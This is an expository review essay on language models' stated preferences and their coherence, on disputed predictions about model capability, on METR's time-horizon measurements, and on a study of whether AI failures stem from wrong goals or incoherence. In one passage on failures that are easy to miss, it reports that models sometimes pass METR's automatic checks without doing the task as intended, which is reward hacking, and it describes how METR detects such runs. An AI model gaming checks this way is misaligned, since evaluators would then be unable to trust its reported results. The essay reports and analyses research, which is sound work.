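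Models often give neutral answers when they are allowed to. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. When the options included "equal preference" and "depends", the models chose one of those two in 48 to 100 per cent of cases. "Depends" is often a reasonable answer to such an abstract question, but it leaves the model's ranking of values incomplete.

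Mahajan and colleagues also compared each model's ranking of 16 values, based on abstract questions, with its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Excluding neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained.

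The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. On close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues average the two orders, so a model that chooses "A" in both counts as indifferent. Averaging made the fitted utilities more accurate, which they take as evidence that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. But a simple bias toward one letter could also explain this, since it would mainly affect close comparisons and largely cancel out in the average. Under either explanation, the coherence is a property of the averaged answers, and a single answer can still depend on the order.

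In other checks, the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar across seven languages and different phrasings and labels, and when the prompts contained typing errors or long passages of unrelated code. None of these variations included a neutral option or required the models to state an amount.

The role a model plays matters much more. When the researchers had a model answer as various politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. One network can thus produce several very different sets of preferences. *Revealed Rationality* recommends keeping the role fixed within each test, so that a change of character doesn't count as incoherence.

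### Risky investments and shopping baskets

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments. One might have an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason in writing first. All twelve were averse to risk, but how averse they were differed between developers, so the choice of developer can change the portfolio.

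The models' rankings of investments were almost perfectly transitive, and the models rejected investments that were worse in both respects. But moving an option within the list, or adding a plainly inferior third investment, could change how strongly a model favoured it. The scores change because the network computes them from the whole prompt, including the irrelevant option. The formula that turns scores into token probabilities doesn't cause the change, since the odds of A against B depend only on the scores of A and B. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of preference stayed relatively stable while its strength varied, and that this variation affected choices only when two options were nearly equal.

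They also trained an open model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion, and its choices matched the target closely. So for this one kind of decision, a developer can specify a utility function and train a model to follow it approximately. The model is not guaranteed to follow the function, as a system that computes each choice from it would be.

Economists have an older test that uses purchases. Suppose a shopper has £10 to spend. When tea costs £1 and coffee £2, the shopper buys two teas and four coffees. When the prices are reversed, the shopper buys four teas and two coffees. Each time, the other basket would have cost only £8, so the two purchases imply opposite preferences, and no utility function in which more is better fits both.

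The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out such contradictions, including ones that run through a chain of baskets. *Revealed Rationality* explains Afriat's theorem, which states that some utility function fits a set of purchases exactly when they satisfy this axiom. Many functions may fit the same purchases, so passing the test doesn't identify the shopper's preferences.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the results of such tests on language models vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends using the tests to diagnose a particular system, not as evidence that a model has a stable utility function. The theory also assumes one agent choosing within explicit budgets, but a prompt is only loosely comparable to a budget.

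### An audit of preferences in dollars

Some software asks a language model what a user would want, fits a utility function to the answers and then makes recommendations. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether one function can fit such answers. They gave six models written descriptions of a user's wishes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. One asked for the most the user would pay for an item. The other presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two.

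The answers to both kinds of question should agree. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for room A, which costs $200, and up to $260 for room B, which costs $210. Room A then leaves the user $100 better off and room B $50, so B would have to become $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model answers the direct question by saying that B could cost up to $20 more than A, that answer favors B, which costs only $10 more, while the estimates favor A.

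The researchers divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of three user descriptions and three domains. They asked each model each of 300 questions 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation between runs can't explain the results. Within each group, they allowed each item to have any value. The lack of fit in the table is the typical error that remains when the items have the best-fitting values, as a percentage of the prices. A reversal means that the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

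| Model | Groups that no utility function fits (of 9) | Lack of fit, flights | Lack of fit, apartments | Lack of fit, hotels | Reversals (of 48 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
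| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

All six models failed the joint test of whether every group fits some utility function. Qwen failed in the fewest groups but had the largest error on hotels. Its answers were therefore probably noisier rather than more consistent, since noise makes a contradiction harder to prove. The two kinds of question gave significantly different amounts in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, but reversed the preferred offer in only 2 to 12.5 per cent.

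With enough repetitions, such a test can detect differences too small to matter, and the errors for flights and apartments were modest. The test also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the user, which ignores tight budgets. Ford and colleagues used a few constructed examples and one wording for each kind of question. People are also known to state inconsistent amounts when a question changes form. Because the audit had no human participants, it can't show whether the models are less consistent than the users whose wishes they estimate, or which kind of question represents those wishes better.

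### Moral judgements

Another study, *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, August 2026), reported contradictions in up to 78 per cent of cases when models made moral judgements. The researchers used four dilemmas, such as whether to tell a mother with dementia that her husband has died. For each dilemma, they wrote three questions in the spirit of each of three schools of ethics: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by consequences; and virtue ethics, which judges the character of the person acting. Three small open models answered the questions. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers checked each set of three answers for conflicts.

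The 78 per cent rate comes from one dilemma, the mother with dementia, under deontology, where seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. The study reports average rates of 25 per cent for deontology, 22 for utilitarianism and about 14 for virtue ethics. However, the individual results in its tables average 25, 19 and 8 per cent, with 19 conflicts in 108 pairs in total.

Even some of these conflicts are doubtful. In the study's worked example for deontology, Llama 3.1 8B answered once that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and once that it depends on weighing honesty against protection from harm. The researchers count this as a conflict because the formal versions of the two answers don't match, but a person could accept both answers. The wording of the questions also favored different conclusions. One described the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and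 another described telling the truth as a failure to protect a vulnerable person. A model that changes its verdict in response to such wording is easily led, which is a weakness in a moral adviser, but the questions it answered were different. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few scenarios, that the wording may have introduced unintended cues and that translation into logic can lose nuance.

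### How regular and contradictory answers can coexist

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still contradict itself about how much better one is than another. Suppose the true utilities of many outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and one way of asking adds 0.2 to the utility of whichever outcome is listed first. Two randomly chosen outcomes usually differ by much more than 0.2, so this bias reverses only about 6 per cent of choices, and a study of choices would find a nearly perfect ranking. But if the model is asked how much better one outcome is than the other, every answer is wrong by 0.2.

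The audit showed a similar pattern, with many disagreements about amounts but few reversals. In the investment experiment, the order of preferences was also stable, but their strength was not. The two literatures also make different comparisons, since Mazeika and colleagues fit one utility function to thousands of answers in a single format, while Ford and colleagues require one function to fit two formats. A model's utilities could be coherent within each format but differ between them, so both findings can be right. No study has yet run both tests on the same models and outcomes.

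A reliable ranking may be enough to choose between options that differ greatly, but it isn't enough to set prices or make close decisions. It also doesn't rule out a money pump, because a trader who controls how the question is asked could get the model to exchange A for B in one format and B for A in the other, charging a fee each time.

### Stated choices and work on tasks

In all these tests, a model states what it or a user would choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences also affect how well models work. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. The researchers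 told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the texts without being told which outcome was at stake.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit call for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
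| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better texts than a competition with no stated outcome, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. A utility maximiser with no reason to limit its effort might write its best text in every case, but the call for effort improved the results, which would then have been impossible. The promised outcome did have some influence, since harmful outcomes led to worse texts. Zhou and Ackerman chose these harmful causes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them.

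Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence of desires that motivate a model in other settings. The models may also have treated the promised funding as fictional, in which case even a real preference would have given them no reason to change their behaviour. Preferences may affect some kinds of behaviour more than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work. Neither result covers the latest frontier models, which Zhou and Ackerman left out because of cost.

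## What the differences imply for expectations about capability

Models' stated preferences among outcomes did not predict how well they wrote for those outcomes. How a system is built can be an equally poor guide to what it will do. *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that nothing in the training or use of language models suggests that they can do any principled reasoning. This is a fair description of the training, since the loss formula has no term for logic or goals, but the conclusion about what models can do is a prediction, and researchers have since tested several like it.

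### Predictions that models would fail

Marcus has made such predictions since December 2012, when he wrote in the New Yorker that deep-learning techniques "have no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he concluded from Apple's puzzle study that even reasoning models don't reason reliably beyond their training distribution. The table compares these and other claims with the evidence up to November 2026.

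| Source | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2012 | Deep learning has no obvious way of performing logical inferences | Refuted for short problems: with reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed every family of questions in propositional logic |
| LeCun, 2023 | Errors accumulate, so models that write one token at a time are doomed on long tasks | Refuted for a few thousand simple steps; standing for unlimited length if errors go unrepaired |
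| Kambhampati, 2024 | Language models cannot plan by themselves | Refuted: Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many tasks as the best classical planner |
| Kambhampati, 2024 | Models retrieve approximate matches instead of reasoning in a principled way | Untested in the strongest models, which outsiders cannot inspect or retrain |
| Farajtabar and colleagues, 2025 | Reasoning models lose all accuracy once a puzzle passes a certain complexity | Standing for the models they tested; untested for GPT-5.5 and later |
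| Marcus, on Apple's 2025 study | Reasoning models do not reason reliably beyond their training distribution | Untested in commercial models, because outsiders do not know the training data |
| Sikka and Sikka, 2025 | Models unavoidably hallucinate on tasks above a certain computational complexity | Refuted for models that write a chain of thought |

Some of the refuted claims described the models of their time well. GPT-4, for example, failed at most planning tasks. The mistake was to attribute the failure to the design, since later models of the same general design succeeded. The claims that still hold are mostly about reliability or how a model reaches its answer.

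### Predictions that models would soon do everything

Many optimistic predictions rely on work by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It found that the horizon at 50 per cent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

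Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares this trend with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress from 2025. AI 2027 predicted that models would complete software tasks that take people months by about now, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. Its creators have since revised their forecasts.

| Source | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| METR's researchers, 2025 | The 50 per cent horizon on software tasks doubles about every seven months, perhaps faster since 2024 | Standing; recent growth has been faster than the seven-month rate |
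| AI 2027, 2025 | Models complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026 | Refuted for public models, which reach about a work week in METR's tests |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Models complete software tasks that take people more than a year by the end of 2027 | Untested |
| A common reading of METR's chart | A long horizon on software tasks shows equal ability at other intellectual work | Refuted: models did much worse on tasks that require judgement |
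| Bubeck, 2026 | Models from GPT-5.5 on no longer fail on puzzles like Apple's | Untested |

The evidence on judgement comes from METR's update of November 2026, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A high score on one benchmark is evidence about performance on similar tasks, and only further tests can show how far that performance extends to other tasks.

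### Guarantees and abilities

A complete planner is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, unless it runs out of time or memory. A language model may also find one, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

An argument based on a system's design can prove that a task is impossible with specified resources. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem proves such a limit for a single forward pass, but it doesn't cover a model that writes a chain of thought before answering.

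The lack of a guarantee still matters when errors have serious consequences. If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (the upper limit of the usual 95 per cent confidence range). This bound applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks, whereas a proof of soundness also covers tasks that nobody has tried.

### The gap between 50 and 80 per cent success

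To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The result describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

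On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). Both figures fit the formula when b is about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 7 minutes at 90 per cent and 7 seconds at 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figure is only an illustration, and METR does not report one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

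Tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for a model, which probably explains so wide a gap. A constant risk of error per minute can't explain it, because that would put the 80 per cent horizon at about 93 minutes. METR illustrates the variation in difficulty with GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

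In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that nobody has shown that the trend holds at 95 or 99 per cent. METR expects it to hold at those levels because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. If the ratio between them stayed as it was for Opus 4.5 and both doubled every four months, the 80 per cent horizon would reach the current 50 per cent level in about 14 months, so reliability would improve but lag behind ability.

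### How long the longest tasks are

METR's measurements became less certain as models began to solve its hardest tasks, because a test can find a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

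*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Naam puts the horizon of the older Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours at 80 per cent success.

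Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons in this 2-to-30-minute range, such as the 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5, are also imprecise, because a small change in success rate can change them a lot.

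### Benchmark tasks and daily work

METR's software tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that they involve no other agents, rarely penalise mistakes and seldom require using a limited resource sparingly. He also considers the sample of human professionals too small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges most of these differences between its tasks and ordinary work. It compares a model with a 2-hour horizon to a new hire, not to someone who already knows the project.

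Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October 2026, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

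Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the difference from METR's results may come from how tasks are timed. METR times general programmers, and an expert inside a company may do the same task up to ten times faster, so the task counts as shorter there. Naam argues that the gap is wider than this can explain and is growing. Success rates at OpenAI still rose quickly, so the company's figures support continued progress, though slower than on METR's benchmark.

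### Failures that are easy to miss

A classical planner that runs out of time or memory returns no plan, so the user knows that the task is unsolved. A language model that fails often returns a complete plan that looks like a correct one. (A model that runs out of tokens before finishing fails as visibly as a planner.)

Whether a system's failures are noticed can matter more than a large difference in success rates. Suppose a dispatcher spends one hour on each delivery problem that the software leaves unsolved, but loses 20 hours when a wrong plan goes unnoticed. With a planner that gives up on 35 per cent of problems, the dispatcher loses an average of 0.35 hours per problem. With a model that always answers and is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the average is 0.4 hours. If a validator catches the model's errors, the average falls to 0.02 hours.

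Automatic scoring can hide failures. Models sometimes pass METR's checks without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Classical systems can also fail unnoticed, when a plan is valid for the description they were given but the description leaves something out. A person can check the description for omissions, whereas a model's chain of thought may not show what produced its answer.

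### Which expectations carry over

Someone used to classical AI may expect a failed exhaustive search to prove that no plan exists. This expectation holds for a language model only when the model runs a complete search program and reports the result correctly.

Stable goals carry over even less, because a language model's choices can change with the role it plays or the format of the question.

Language models only partly provide the repeatable behaviour expected of classical AI systems. A language model can give nearly the same answers each time someone repeats a question. But engineers usually also want a system's output to stay the same when an irrelevant detail of the input changes, and a language model's output can change in such cases.

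Formal complexity limits every system in the worst case, but it is a poor guide to which problems a language model will fail. GPT-5 failed some easy lift problems, for example, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs. The result also depends on how familiar the problem is, how many steps the answer needs and how easily the model can read the input.

### Wrong goals or inconsistent errors

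A system that pursues a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while one without a stable goal should fail differently from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used this idea to ask how advanced models will fail. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

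Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as

Σ Variance / Σ Error

where the sums run over all the questions. It is 0 if a model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

For programming tasks, each software test counted as 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose the code passes a test in 90 per cent of runs. The squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the error-incoherence, which is the variance as a share of their sum, is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. If the code passes in only 10 per cent of runs, the error-incoherence is 0.1.

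The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on programming and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. Error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models tend to do both on harder questions, but the pattern also appeared among runs on the same question. When the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length, errors were less consistent in the longer runs, while accuracy was almost the same.

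Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with small transformers trained to imitate an optimisation program step by step, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, so they learned the right target at a smaller size than they needed to follow a long sequence of steps to it.

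Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is often impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the technical measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. The programming example supports him, because code that nearly always passes a test scores as more incoherent than code that nearly always fails it. He also argues that no result of these experiments could have justified the conclusions about future AI. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the results also fit an explanation that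 doesn't depend on the models tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* is more favourable, but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

A model can also make consistent errors without having a wrong goal. One that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has high bias because it has learned a wrong fact. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training targets for their tasks were essentially correct, and they expect bias to dominate where developers train a model towards a wrong target. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often that would happen.

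Models can become less coherent while their time horizons grow, because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is due to variance. If a model's error falls from 40 to 10 per cent while the share due to variance rises from 25 to 60 per cent, the error due to variance still falls from 10 to 6 per cent. The measure also differs from logical consistency, since a model that repeats the same contradictory forecasts in every run has almost no variance.

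### What might be missing

Thore Graepel, one of the main creators of AlphaGo, has left Google DeepMind to build systems that he thinks can reason. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly through a move that its neural network estimated a human professional would play with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search found that the move led to a better position. Graepel thinks language models have only the network's kind of intuition, and that a chain of thought prolongs this intuition without adding a separate way to check it. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 summarised his essay and the replies in *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026).

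Graepel wants a system to keep an explicit record of what has been established, what remains uncertain and what has been ruled out. A language model could propose the next step, but a separate judge would assess how much that step reduced the uncertainty. He argues that people need such a record, for example, to find out whether a wrong medical diagnosis came from bad evidence or a bad inference. LeCun praised the essay and wrote that real reasoning must involve search, which language models lack.

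David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto replied that people also lack an inspectable record of their beliefs and invent explanations afterwards. Graepel answered that people reason well only with pen, paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud then suggested that language models with similar tools would meet Graepel's definition. Both accept that a structure around the model could supply much of what it lacks, so their views are closer than they first appear.

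Marcus thinks language models lack explicit symbols, and he attributes much of their recent progress to code interpreters, verifiers and other symbolic tools. Agents that write their own simulations fit this account, but Gemini's planning results do not, because Gemini produced them without tools.

According to Graepel, the leading laboratories are betting on scale instead. They can point to the gains in planning from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and the rising success rates at OpenAI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and observed no bottleneck. But outsiders can't fully check this finding, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most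 informative, which Anthropic removed.

### What each position implies for 2028

The expectations below are inferences from the arguments, not forecasts by the people named.

| Position | Expected by 2028 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: explicit symbols are missing | Most gains come from tools, and models alone remain unreliable | A model without tools completes day-long tasks with 99 per cent success |
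| LeCun: search and another architecture are missing | Language models still fail when a new problem requires extensive search | A language model without an external search program matches planners in entirely new domains |
| Graepel: a record of beliefs and a separate judge are missing | Systems with both produce findings that people can audit; ordinary models remain unreliable where no program can check them | Ordinary models become dependable in medicine or produce a strong new scientific theory |
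| Laboratory researchers: further training is enough | Horizons keep growing, and models improve at judgement as well as at checkable tasks | Progress continues only where programs can score the answers |

If the 3.6-month doubling time held until November 2028, a horizon of one work week would grow to about 100 work weeks. That growth would not settle the dispute if agents achieved it by writing and running their own search programs. Marcus could attribute the growth to the symbols, LeCun to the search, and the laboratories to the training that taught the model to write the programs. Comparing the same model with and without such tools, on work that no program can score, would better distinguish these explanations.
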